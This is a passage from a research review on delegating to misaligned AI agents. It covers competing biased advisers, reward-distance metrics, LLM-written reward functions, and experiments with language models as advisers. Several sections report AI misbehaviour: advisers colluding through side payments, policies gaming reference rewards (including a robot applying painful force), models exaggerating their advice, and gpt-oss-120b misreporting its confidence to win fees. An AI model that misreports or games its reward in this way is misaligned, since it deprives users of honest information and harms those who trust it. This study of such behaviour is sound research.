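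Nobody yet knows whether 3/2 is the lowest possible limit. The best example Yachbes and Tardos found has six bits and a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. Their figures assume that when several rules suit the adviser equally well, it picks the one that helps the user most. A user who reasons correctly never does worse with advice than without it, but an aligned adviser would have told her every bit.

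### Several competing advisers

A user may do much better with several misaligned advisers than with one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model prefers better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every company has a model, these biases cancel out on average, although no single model is well aligned.

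Their condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utility functions comes close to the user's. With action $a$, state $y$, non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and any constant $c$, they require

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \leq \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

The user's utility function must lie near the convex hull of the advisers' utility functions, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.

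Suppose two airlines, X and Y, offer flights that differ in comfort on a scale from 0 to 1. The user cares only about comfort. X's adviser values comfort too, but adds 0.6 for X's flights, while Y's adviser adds 0.2 for Y's. Each utility function corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the weight on comfort and the extra value placed on X. The user is at (1, 0), X's adviser at (1, 0.6) and Y's at (1, −0.2). The hull of the advisers' two points is the line between them, and the user lies on it, a quarter of the way from Y's adviser to X's. Giving X's adviser a weight of 1/4 and Y's a weight of 3/4 reproduces the user's utility exactly, whereas a simple average would leave a bias of 0.2 towards X. A third adviser off this line would turn the hull into a triangle, which would contain the utility functions of more kinds of user.

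The user never has to work out the weights, which appear only in the proof. The proof is easiest to follow if she tests all the advisers and then relies on the best one. Suppose she relies on an adviser that puts her on an X flight when a Y flight would be 0.1 more comfortable. Y's adviser could win her over by offering honest advice, and would gain 0.1 from the extra comfort and 0.2 from the choice of airline. The biased advice is therefore not an equilibrium. If it favoured Y instead, X's adviser would have the same kind of reason to offer honest advice.

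In the general case, no adviser in equilibrium gains by switching to the advice that a perfectly aligned AI would give, so the weighted average of their utilities is at least as high as it would be after such a switch. This average is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's own utility (apart from the constant), so she gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, minus $2\varepsilon$.

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result, which differ in how the user deals with the advisers.

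- If she picks the best single adviser after a trial period, the guarantee needs only the hull condition.
- If she consults all of them before each decision, the same guarantee holds as long as one aligned adviser could have taught her which action is best. Her choice then depends on what she learns and not on who told her.
- If an aligned adviser could teach her only roughly how good each action is, she can commit to reporting her expectations honestly and to choosing better actions with higher probability, without always taking the best. The theorem also requires the two sides' information to overlap, so that each piece is worth less to someone who has the other.

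The last guarantee has three further error terms, which come from inaccurate estimates, conversations that fail to reach agreement, and imperfect choices. These shrink only slowly as the conversation gets longer. With three possible actions, keeping each term to 0.1 takes more than $10^{24}$ rounds by the paper's formula. The trial period seems by far the most useful version in practice, and it resembles what a company does before signing a contract with one AI provider.

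All three results depend partly on competition between the advisers. Collina and colleagues show that the hull condition alone is not enough if each adviser commits to the rule that would suit it best as the only adviser. The results also assume that the advisers reach an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute, that the user draws correct conclusions from what they tell her, and that the advisers commit to their rules. Collina and colleagues expect cheap-talk models to become more relevant if AI agents increasingly adapt over time.

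### Testing the hull condition

To test whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt describing an ordinary person with common sense. These ratings stood in for the user's utility. They then used 100 variations of the prompt to produce 100 imperfect advisers, and fitted a weighted combination of the advisers' ratings to the user's. On scenarios held back from the fitting, the best combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's.

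For films, Collina and colleagues used people's average ratings as the user's utility and again created 100 advisers by varying a prompt. The error fell by about 71% with weights that added up to 1 and by 75% without that restriction. The simple average did worse than the best single adviser, so the choice of weights matters. The best unrestricted combinations used about 18 of the 100 advisers for ethics and 26 for films. Results were similar with advisers based on distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

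They also compared nine language models with individual Americans who had answered opinion polls. On the four sets of questions they report, combinations of models matched people's answers better than the best single model did, and the match generally improved as they added models.

These tests support the idea that a mixture can be closer to a person than any of its parts. They do not show that $\varepsilon$ is small, because the theorems need the error to be small for every action and state, while the tests measure average error. The ethics test is also easy because the same language model simulates the user and all the advisers, so any bias it has is on both sides of the comparison. The film ratings and polls avoid this problem because they come from people.

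Another set of experiments computed equilibria for small games with up to six advisers, in which the user relies on the best one. The user got more than the theorem's guaranteed minimum in most games and exactly that minimum in the rest. Adding a second adviser usually brought a significant improvement.

### Shared biases and collusion

Collina and colleagues suggest one reason to expect the hull condition to hold. If developers all aim at the user's utility and miss it independently, in directions that average out, the average of many AIs' utilities will be close to the user's. By their formula, 415 AIs are enough for ten actions, ten states, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Far fewer might be enough with well-chosen weights, but the independence assumption is more doubtful. Developers train on similar data with similar methods, and averaging would not remove a bias that all their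 models share, just as averaging reward models does not remove a shared bias.

Suppose airlines X and Y each run half of all flights, and comfort is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an adviser adds 0.5 for the airline it favours, its reward function is 0.70 from the user's on a scale from 0 to 2, whichever airline that is. If she consults one adviser that favours X and one that favours Y, the biases cancel and she loses nothing. If both favour X, they will both put her on an X flight unless the Y flight is more than 0.5 better, and neither has any reason to undercut the other. She can then lose almost 0.5 on a single trip, even though each adviser's distance from her is the same as before.

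A principal who chooses several advisers should therefore care more that their biases differ than that each bias is small. Adding an adviser with an extreme preference for Y would restore the guarantee, even though the principal would be foolish to rely on that adviser alone.

Collusion is a separate problem, because a Nash equilibrium rules out only gains that one adviser could make by acting alone. The hull condition still gives some protection. If it holds exactly, the weighted average of the advisers' utilities rises and falls with the user's, so no agreement can make all the advisers with positive weight in that average better off than honest advice would. Payments between advisers change this. In the original pair, X's adviser adds 0.6 for its own airline and Y's adds 0.2. Putting the user on an X flight that is 0.1 less comfortable raises the utility of X's adviser by 0.5 and lowers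 that of Y's by 0.3. If their owners value money equally, X can pay Y the equivalent of 0.4, leaving both 0.1 better off while the user loses 0.1. Neither adviser's utility function has changed, so a principal who had measured both correctly would still not anticipate this.

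## Simulation tests of whether distance predicts loss

The theorems on reward distance give an upper bound on a principal's loss, but she also wants to know what loss to expect. In a simulation, researchers can write down both reward functions, find the agent's policy and calculate the principal's regret. They can then check whether regret rises with distance.

### Random environments

Skalse and colleagues ran a large test on randomly generated Markov decision processes with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They drew several random reward functions for each process, which gave them 49,152 pairs. In each pair, they treated one function as the principal's and the other as the agent's, and calculated the principal's regret if the agent follows the best policy for its own function. This regret is closer to what a principal wants to know than the worst-case regret in their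 theorems, which allows for any policy the agent might prefer to her current one.

The simulation tests correlated regret with 223 distance measures, each combining a method of canonicalising the reward functions, a method of normalising them and a method of measuring the distance between them. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the typical error a principal would make if she predicted regret from distance with a straight line. If she ignored the distance and always guessed the average regret, her error would be 100%.

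| Canonicalisation | Norms used | Correlation with regret | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | $L_2$ for both steps | 0.778 | 63% |
| DARD | $L_2$ for both steps | 0.782 | 62% |
| STARC (value-adjusted levelling) | $L_2$ for both steps | 0.856 | 52% |
| STARC (value-adjusted levelling) | $L_1$ for both steps | 0.873 | 49% |
| EPIC | Largest value ($L_\infty$), weighted for normalising only | 0.052 | 100% |

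Even the $L_1$ version of STARC therefore leaves about half of the error. It still does better than the older measures, and this advantage holds across different norms. With the same norms, value-adjusted levelling beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 comparisons. Eight of the ten best measures used value-adjusted levelling, and the other two used a variant that removes potential shaping but not redistribution. That variant did well only with norms that weight each step by its probability and so ignore impossible steps.

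Impossible steps may also explain the last row. The weighted norm sets the scale using only steps that can happen, but the unweighted norm then takes the largest difference over all steps, including impossible ones. When each action leads to only a few states, the largest difference will often be on a step the agent can never take.

### Why random environments may flatter the measures

Random rewards make regret unusually easy to predict from distance. Suppose an agent chooses among many options, and the principal's reward and the proxy reward for each option both follow a bell curve with mean 0. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two and $M$ the average reward of the principal's best option. The option with the highest proxy reward is then worth $\rho M$ to her on average. Her worst option is worth about $-M$, so the average loss as a share of her range is

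$$\frac{M - \rho M}{2M} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

The average loss, as a fraction of the range, is the square of the Pearson distance that EPIC uses. If the distance $d$ is scaled to run from 0 to 2, the loss is $d^2/4$, so a distance of 1 means an average loss of 25% of the range. The distance alone is enough to predict the loss here because the proxy's errors are spread evenly over the options.

A real proxy's errors can be concentrated in a few options. Suppose the traveller's agent chooses among 1,000 hotels whose values to her follow a bell curve from about −3.2 to 3.2. The proxy is right about 999 of them but scores the other, which is worth −3, at 5. The distance is 0.25, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.6%. But the agent books the overrated hotel, and she loses about 96% of the difference in value between the best and worst hotels.

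The formula can also predict too much loss. In the earlier example of an agent that can keep a ticket on hold, it predicts a loss of 46% at a STARC distance of 1.36, but the traveller lost nothing. At a slightly larger distance, she lost the whole range. Such thresholds are probably rarer in random environments, where an agent can seldom stay in one rewarding state indefinitely.

A correlation also depends on how widely the distances vary, so a measure that separates good proxies from bad ones can be nearly useless for choosing among good ones. Several carefully designed agents will all be fairly close to the principal's goals. If their distances vary only a fifth as much as in the random test, and the scatter around the trend stays the same, a correlation of 0.856 falls to 0.31.

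### Distances estimated from samples

Researchers can calculate a distance exactly when there are 32 states. In larger environments they have to estimate it, and the estimate can be far from the true distance, as in Skalse and colleagues' robot-arm task. The table gives all four of their estimates, which use the $L_2$ norm, and adds the correlation each implies.

| Compared reward | Expected distance | Estimated distance | Implied correlation |
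|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy of the true reward | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Reward with a second, less valuable target | Small | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 | 0.05 |
| Negated copy | 2 | 1.71 | −0.46 |

The estimate for the negated copy is too small, which does not fit Skalse and colleagues' explanation that random errors only add to the distance. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both results, since they pull every correlation towards zero. The estimates then cluster around 1.41, and the reward with a second target looks almost as bad as a random one. A principal could calibrate the method by including a shaped copy of a known reward, as Skalse and colleagues did. If the estimated distance for that copy is 0.90, she knows that an agent with an estimate of 0.95 might share her goals exactly.

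A different problem arises when she knows the rewards only for recorded steps, such as those in data from past behaviour. These can be a small fraction of all possible steps. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 possible steps if the agent can jump from any square to any other, but fewer than 400 if it can move only one square at a time.

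EPIC removes potential shaping by averaging rewards over all next states, and it fails if the average covers a different set of next states for each starting state. Let $m(s)$ be the average potential of the states that follow $s$ in the sample. If the canonicalisation averages only over recorded steps, the shaping that remains is

$$\gamma^2 m(s') - \gamma m(s)$$

plus a constant. With full coverage, $m$ is the same for every state and nothing remains that could affect the distance. On the grid, however, the recorded next states are the neighbouring squares. If the potential changes evenly across the grid, their average is just $\Phi(s)$, except at the edges. What remains is then $\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big)$, which is the original shaping multiplied by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, EPIC would leave 95% of the shaping in place, and could report a large distance between two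 reward functions that rank all policies alike.

DARD is also sensitive to missing steps. The proposed fix, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds further averages to the canonicalisation so that it can work with many distributions of recorded steps. Its designers tested it in seven domains, including a grid world, the video games *Montezuma's Revenge* and *StarCraft II*, and the hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database. In the last experiment, they inferred reward functions from the behaviour of different agents and used the distances to work out which agent each function came from. They report that SRRD performed better than the existing measures, placing rewards from the same agent closer together and rewards from different agents further apart.

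This shows that a distance can be used to identify an agent by its goals even from patchy data, but not that the distance predicts regret, since two agents can be easy to tell apart and equally good for the principal. According to the same paper, STARC metrics need a value function for each reward, which takes much more computation than EPIC's averages and partly defeats the purpose of avoiding training. The extra computation seems acceptable for a principal who has a few candidate reward functions and a good simulator, but it matters more if she wants to screen hundreds before training anything.

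### Reward functions written by a language model

A distance between reward functions could realistically be used to screen candidates, because language models can now write reward functions in large numbers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares methods that automate the writing of reward functions. In these methods, a language model writes several reward functions as code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the code after feedback on the results. The paper's benchmark for such methods is called BIRD.

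One study measured the EPIC distance between the best reward function from each round and the reference reward that comes with the simulated task. It tested four methods, with ten runs of five rounds each, on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and four movement tasks from MuJoCo. On the robot-arm tasks, three methods produced rewards at a distance of about 0.2 and the fourth at about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the movement tasks, the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

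EPIC could therefore distinguish the model's rewards from random ones, but it could not predict which of the model's rewards would work best. The researchers ranked the trained policies by benchmark score within each task and calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders, between rank and distance. The correlation was −0.08 for the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 for the movement tasks, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. Revising the rewards did not bring them closer to the reference either. Out of 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten.

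Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for a principal.

The reference reward can itself be a poor guide to what people want. The BIRD paper found clear examples in HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In a task from another set, an assistive robot scored well on the reference reward for scratching an itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

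But the researchers did not measure EPIC distances on these tasks. They did measure them on the robot-arm tasks, where raters' judgments of whether the robot had completed the task correlated well with the benchmark score (0.78). There were only two raters, and both had co-written the paper. Still, hackable rewards look like a weak explanation for the result on those tasks.

The benchmark score differs from the reference reward. For the robot-arm tasks, the score is the share of attempts in which the robot succeeds, while the reference reward also gives credit for reaching and grasping along the way. A reward function could omit this credit and still produce a robot that succeeds. The theorems connect distance to regret under the reference reward, so a direct test would have scored the policies by that reward.

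The choice of sampled steps is another possible cause. All 1,024 came from the behaviour of a competent policy. Gleave and colleagues' Mirage example showed that two rewards can agree in every state an expert visits and differ badly in others. A policy that is still learning, or that has found a way to exploit the reward, spends its time in states the expert doesn't visit.

The rewards also differed in how easy they were to learn from, and this explanation has the most direct support. In one run, the model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button. After a million training steps, the policy trained on the best one succeeded 89% of the time, and the policy trained on the worst one never succeeded. The researchers chose a modest learning algorithm because a stronger one solves several of the robot-arm tasks under almost any reasonable reward. If the differences between rewards disappear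 when the learner improves, they cannot be due mainly to differences in goals. EPIC is designed to ignore potential shaping, a kind of change designers use to speed up learning, so it leaves out some of what determined the scores.

Finally, the comparison covered only the best reward from each round, and the methods had already nearly solved six of the ten robot-arm tasks, so there was little variation to predict. EPIC distances of 0.20 and 0.26 correspond to average losses of 4% and 7% of the range under the formula for random rewards, and training noise could easily hide that difference.

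These results count against using EPIC to choose between plausible reward functions before a short training run, though they do not refute the regret bounds, which do not cover how quickly an agent learns. EPIC's ability to reject random rewards may not help much, because a language model seldom writes rewards that bad. In a separate experiment, the researchers checked whether each new reward function gave an expert policy more reward than a random policy, and this check rejected none of about 600 candidates. A STARC metric sampled over a wider range of behaviour might do better, but the BIRD researchers did not try one.

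### Varying goals and competence separately

The BIRD scores combine losses from agents with the wrong goal and losses from agents that failed to learn how to pursue their goal. Sourbut and colleagues separated these two causes in simulations of delegation games. They varied one of their four measures at a time (individual alignment, individual capability, collective alignment and collective capability) and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each, found all the outcomes that agents with those measures could reach, and averaged the principals' welfare over them. They considered only outcomes in which nobody randomises, because they had no practical way to find all the others.

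The principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Sourbut and colleagues also conclude that alignment matters more than capability in these games, since agents can coordinate easily when there are few outcomes. That conclusion is less secure, because part of their evidence is that welfare rises less steeply with individual alignment, which on its own would suggest that alignment has a smaller effect.

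They repeated the exercise with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the fixed measures set anywhere from 0 to 1. Welfare still depended on each measure in much the same way, but their bound on the principals' loss became looser in larger games and at lower values of the fixed measures. A short calculation shows why size matters. Suppose every principal's payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over $N$ outcomes, and each agent has an individual alignment of 0.9. The part of the bound that covers misaligned agents is then

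$$4 \times (1-0.9) \times 0.289\sqrt{N} \approx 0.12\sqrt{N},$$

where 0.289 is the standard deviation of the payoffs. This is 0.37 for 10 outcomes, 1.2 for 100 and 3.7 for 1,000, although nobody can lose more than 1. The bound has to allow for the possibility that the whole disagreement between principal and agent falls on a single outcome, and a larger game has more total disagreement to concentrate there. If the disagreement were spread at random and one agent could choose the outcome alone, the formula for random rewards would put the average loss at about 1%.

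A principal would also have to estimate the measures from what she observes. Alignment is easier to estimate, because she can calculate it from a sample of outcomes if she knows what each is worth to her and to the agent. A larger game does not require a larger sample. If the true alignment is 0.5, a random sample of 100 outcomes gives a typical error of about 0.04, whether the game has 1,000 outcomes or 10,000. The sample must be random, so she cannot simply use the outcomes that agents choose to bring about.

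Capability is harder because it compares what an agent achieved with what it could have achieved. Suppose a self-driving car always takes the beachfront route and gets a utility of 3. Its owner can't tell whether that was the best it could do unless she has seen what happens on the motorway. If all utilities are non-negative and she has once seen the car get 5 there while the other cars behaved as before, then its capability is at most 3/5. If she has never seen it do anything else, she can't rule anything out. She also has to observe the agents separately and together, because an agent that performs well alone may cooperate badly.

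Sourbut and colleagues tested such estimates on 100 random games with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes, and found that alignment was far easier to infer than capability. The BIRD results suggest that this is a problem for a principal, because alignment may not be what distinguishes the agents she is considering.

### Reward models for language models

The tests described above used grids, games, robots and medical records. Researchers seem to have made little use of EPIC or STARC in 2025 and 2026 on the reward models that developers use to train language models, although these would be an obvious application. Canonicalisation is simple for such models. If a prompt is the state and a complete answer is the action, one only has to subtract the average score for each prompt, then normalise.

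Developers instead rely largely on benchmarks of human or expert judgements. A typical benchmark contains prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and measures how often the reward model scores the better answer higher. Lambert and colleagues introduced benchmarks for reward models in 2024 that cover communication, safety and reasoning, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. These benchmarks are practical because people can say which of two answers is better without writing down a reward function. A distance would require a numerical true reward for every sampled answer.

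Distance and accuracy on pairs can rank reward models differently, and neither is the same as regret. Suppose three answers to a prompt are worth 9, 7 and 1 to the principal, and three reward models score them as follows.

| Model's scores | Pairs ranked correctly | Distance (0 to 2) | Loss if the agent gives the top-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 6 | 3 of 3 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 7, 9, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.48 | 2 |
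| 9, 1, 7 | 2 of 3 | 1.44 | 0 |

Accuracy distinguishes the first two models, which are almost the same distance from the principal, but not the last two. The last model is by far the furthest from the principal, though it is harmless as long as the best answer is available. A benchmark can measure something closer to regret by having the reward model score many answers to the same prompt and checking the quality of the one with the highest score. This takes more human judgements per prompt, and the answers have to include the strange ones that a language model might produce once trained to maximise the score.

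## Experiments with people and language models

A principal seldom has her own reward function or the agent's in writing, so when she decides whether to delegate, she has to guess what the agent will choose. She may also rely on what the agent tells her. Researchers have tested how accurately people guess, and how language models report what they know when the models' payoff differs from the user's.

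### What people expect an AI to choose

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) paid 300 people in the United States to make nine decisions and then predict how an AI would make the same decisions for a user. The decisions included betting tokens on a gamble, sharing tokens with a stranger and playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to answer for a busy user but given no information about that user's tastes. Participants saw these instructions and earned a bonus for every prediction within 10% of the AI's average choice. The table shows six of the nine decisions.

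| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction | GPT-4o's average choice | Accuracy | Self-projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| The same, but the recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days they would take over 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
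| Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The accuracy column shows how far the average prediction moved from people's own choices towards the AI's. Accuracy would be 1 if participants had predicted the AI perfectly and 0 if they had assumed the AI chooses as people do. In the first row, the prediction is 4.4 tokens from people's average and 17.3 from the AI's, which gives 4.4/(4.4 + 17.3) = 0.20. Accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.20 for all nine decisions. He and colleagues call this error anthropomorphic projection.

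The measure ignores direction, so it overstates the accuracy of the participants in the third row. They expected the AI to bet slightly more than people do, but it bet far less. With direction included, their accuracy would be −0.22.

The last column measures a separate error, self-projection. Participants who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give 3.5 more than other participants predicted. The AI's answer didn't depend on who was asking, so the correct difference was zero. Participants' choices also predicted their guesses about a sharing decision they had never made themselves, so they were not simply repeating their earlier answers. Someone who knows little about AI might reasonably treat her own choice as a clue to what is normal, and expect the AI to do what is normal.

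People who used AI often made the same errors. A second group of 300 predicted other people's choices instead of the AI's. They projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their predictions were much more accurate on average.

The size of the first error depends on the model, and GPT-4o is now an old one. Participants' predictions were closer to the choices of two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, than to GPT-4o's. He and colleagues expect self-projection to last longer than the first error, because people with different tastes will make different predictions about the same AI, no matter how closely its choices match the average person's.

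The gap between GPT-4o's choice and people's average choice corresponds to the bias in the economic models. For the first decision, this gap is 22 tokens, while people's own choices have a standard deviation of 26. If everyone delegated this decision to GPT-4o, and each person's loss were the squared distance between its choice and her own, the average loss would be $22^2 + 26^2$, or about 1,130 with unrounded figures. An AI that gave away the average amount would still leave 58% of that loss, because people's choices differ.

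### How wrong expectations distort delegation

He and colleagues built a model of what these errors do to delegation, which can be applied to layovers. Suppose the layover that suits an average traveller varies from trip to trip with a standard deviation of one hour, and one traveller always likes $\theta$ hours more than average. The AI knows what each trip requires but not her taste, and it adds a bias $b$ that may vary between trips. If the bias averages zero, her expected loss from delegating is

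$$\mathbb{E}[b^2] + \theta^2.$$

She can either book the layover that suits her on an average trip, for an expected loss of 1, or study the trip at a cost of $c$ and get the layover exactly right.

She misjudges the first option because she expects the AI to show only a fraction $r$ of its bias and to share a fraction $\rho$ of her taste. The loss she expects is

$$r^2\,\mathbb{E}[b^2] + (1-\rho)^2\theta^2.$$

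With $r = 0.15$ and $\rho = 0.4$, which are typical of the experiment, she counts about 2% of the loss from the AI's bias and 36% of the loss from her own unusual taste. The next table assumes that the AI has no bias and that studying the trip is not worth the effort.

| Her taste, in hours above average | True loss from delegating | Loss she expects | What she does | Her actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
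| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | Delegates | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.52 | Delegates | 1.44 |
| 1.6 | 2.56 | 0.92 | Delegates | 2.56 |
| 1.7 | 2.89 | 1.04 | Books her usual layover | 1 |

People with unusual preferences should delegate less because the AI makes the same choice for everyone, so their loss from delegating grows with the square of their distance from the average. In this example, people whose taste is more than one hour from the average shouldn't delegate. Self-projection raises that limit to $1/(1-0.4) = 1.67$ hours, so everyone between the two limits delegates when they shouldn't. A traveller at 1.7 hours ends up better off than one at 1.6 because she is far enough from the average to notice the mismatch and decide for herself.

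An exception occurs when the AI's bias is always in the same direction. GPT-4o would give a stranger 49 of a person's 100 tokens, so an unusually generous person who would give half could safely let it decide.

The model also implies that a better AI can leave people worse off. Suppose all travellers have the same taste and the AI always books layovers that are too long by a fixed amount. If the excess is 6.8 hours, a traveller with $r = 0.15$ expects delegating to lose her $(0.15 \times 6.8)^2 = 1.04$, so she books for herself. If developers reduce the excess to 6.6 hours, she expects to lose 0.98, delegates, and actually loses 43.6. This result assumes that she never learns from experience, but she would surely notice six extra hours in an airport. Smaller errors could persist for longer in decisions whose results are less visible. He and colleagues did not let participants delegate, so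 their model predicts excessive delegation but they did not observe it.

### Advice from a model with a bias

A user who keeps a decision may still ask the AI for advice. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as advisers in the cheap-talk game, where the adviser wants a higher action than the user by a bias $b$. The prompt gave the model the state, the bias and both payoff rules, and asked for a single message. The experiment used five levels of bias and 200 states, with prompts that were neutral, stressed the model's own payoff or stressed honesty.

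The study tested eight language models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The pooled results exclude Llama because it often broke the required format.

Both payoff rules are known here, so one can calculate the distance between them. If all states and actions are weighted equally, the correlation between the rules is $1/\sqrt{1+10b^2}$, and for small biases the distance is about 3.2 times the bias. The table shows this distance alongside the amount of information in the messages, on a scale from 0 (the message reveals nothing about the state) to 1 (it reveals which twentieth of the range contains the state).

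| Bias | Distance (0 to 2) | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best equilibrium | User's loss if she believes the number | User's loss in that equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0064 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0144 | 0.0352 |

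As the bias grew, the models' messages became less and less true but only slightly less informative. The models typically reported the state plus their bias, whereas in equilibrium they would name a vague interval. With a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12, the typical message was 0.62. Whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty made almost no difference.

A user who knows the adviser's bias can subtract it and learn the state almost exactly. A user who believes the adviser's number takes the action the adviser prefers, which gives the same result as full delegation. Both users lose less than they would in the equilibrium. But outside an experiment, users have no prompt in which to look up the bias, and an adviser that kept learning might exaggerate more.

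Cai and Wang reported in 2006 that human advisers in such games also reveal less as the bias grows, but still more than the equilibrium predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had no human participants of their own, so they can compare only the general pattern, not the amounts revealed.

The models may be able to play the equilibrium even though they failed to. When the prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. The reasoning models may have recalled the formula from their training data, since it is a textbook result. The researchers nearly missed this ability because the program they had planned to use to decode messages misread intervals as single numbers. It rated GPT-5.5's messages at the lowest bias as nearly uninformative, but when the researchers checked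 the text, they found that 80% of those messages stated the exact equilibrium intervals.

Vagueness also didn't benefit the models in this experiment, because the scoring program learned each model's habits and corrected for constant exaggeration. Under this scoring, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.0144 by revealing everything and 0.0496 by following the vaguer equilibrium strategy. The benchmark therefore doesn't show what these models would do if they could gain by being vague.

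### Confidence reports for a fee

An AI agent may also advise the user on whether to delegate to it. In *The Confidence Game* by Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), a completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent succeeds with probability 0.85 on easy tasks and 0.15 on hard ones. She can't tell which kind she has, so the agent first reports high or low confidence. Doing the task herself is worth 0.50 and delegating is worth the agent's chance of success minus 0.10, so she should delegate if that chance is above 0.60.

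The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. Its only reason to be honest is a second round, in which the user may refuse to hire an agent she no longer trusts. She sees whether the agent succeeded only if she delegated.

Arghal and colleagues prove that the agent is not fully honest in any equilibrium where its reports affect its payoff. If the user expected every report to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. The agent could then exaggerate without harming its reputation.

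gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played the agent. The prompt described it as strategic, instructed it to maximise its payoff, and gave its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and low confidence on only about 2% of easy ones. Other wordings of the prompt raised the 56% figure to as much as 86%.

The agent's payoff rule is the same for every task, but its distance from the user's depends on how many tasks are hard. On easy tasks, the user wants to delegate as much as the agent wants the fee. The table weights easy and hard tasks by how often they occur. It applies the measured misreporting rates to both agents, although the prompt always described the model as highly able.

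| | Able agent | Less able agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that are easy | 80% | 20% |
| Distance from the user (0 to 2) | 1.13 | 1.87 |
| User's payoff if she does everything herself | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Her payoff with honest reports | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Her payoff if she believes the misreports | 0.65 | 0.35 |

With the less able agent, a user who believed the reports would be better off without any agent. If she knew how it misreports, she could refuse to hire it and get back to 0.50, which is still 0.05 less than honest reports would give her. With the able agent, this knowledge wouldn't help her recover anything, because delegating after a confident report would still be her best choice. Averaged over the situations that Arghal and colleagues studied, misreporting deprives a trusting user of 68% of what she would gain from an honest agent. She can't recover 71% of that loss however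 well she understands the agent, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

Before it chose a report, the model had to state the payoff it expected from each report in each round. The stated totals were equal in 1,253 cases. In another 2,746, one report had a higher total, and the model chose that report 95.2% of the time, so its errors were mostly in predicting payoffs. Where the user was certain to delegate after a confident report, the model's stated payoffs implied only a 68% probability of delegation.

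This consistency may be partly due to the question, because writing out the payoffs may have led the model to act on them. When a different prompt asked how likely the user was to delegate, the model's payoff was 18% lower than it could have been, mostly because the model didn't act on its own answer.

Arghal and colleagues also tested the model on real mathematics questions, for which it had to judge its own chances of being correct. It overstated its accuracy by 10 percentage points when asked directly and by 19 in the game. Its confidence also distinguished correct answers from wrong ones less well in the game, where it was only 0.139 higher for correct answers, compared with 0.285 when the model was asked directly. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.90, 87% were correct when the model was asked directly and 74% were correct in the game.

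### Effort that benefits another agent

Some models do more for others than their assigned payoff would justify. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies pairs of agents. Each agent must choose an option for its own case, and one of the options is unsafe. Only its partner can find out which one. To do so, the partner must pay a fee $k$ and give up a reward of 0.35 from its own work. It can then post a warning.

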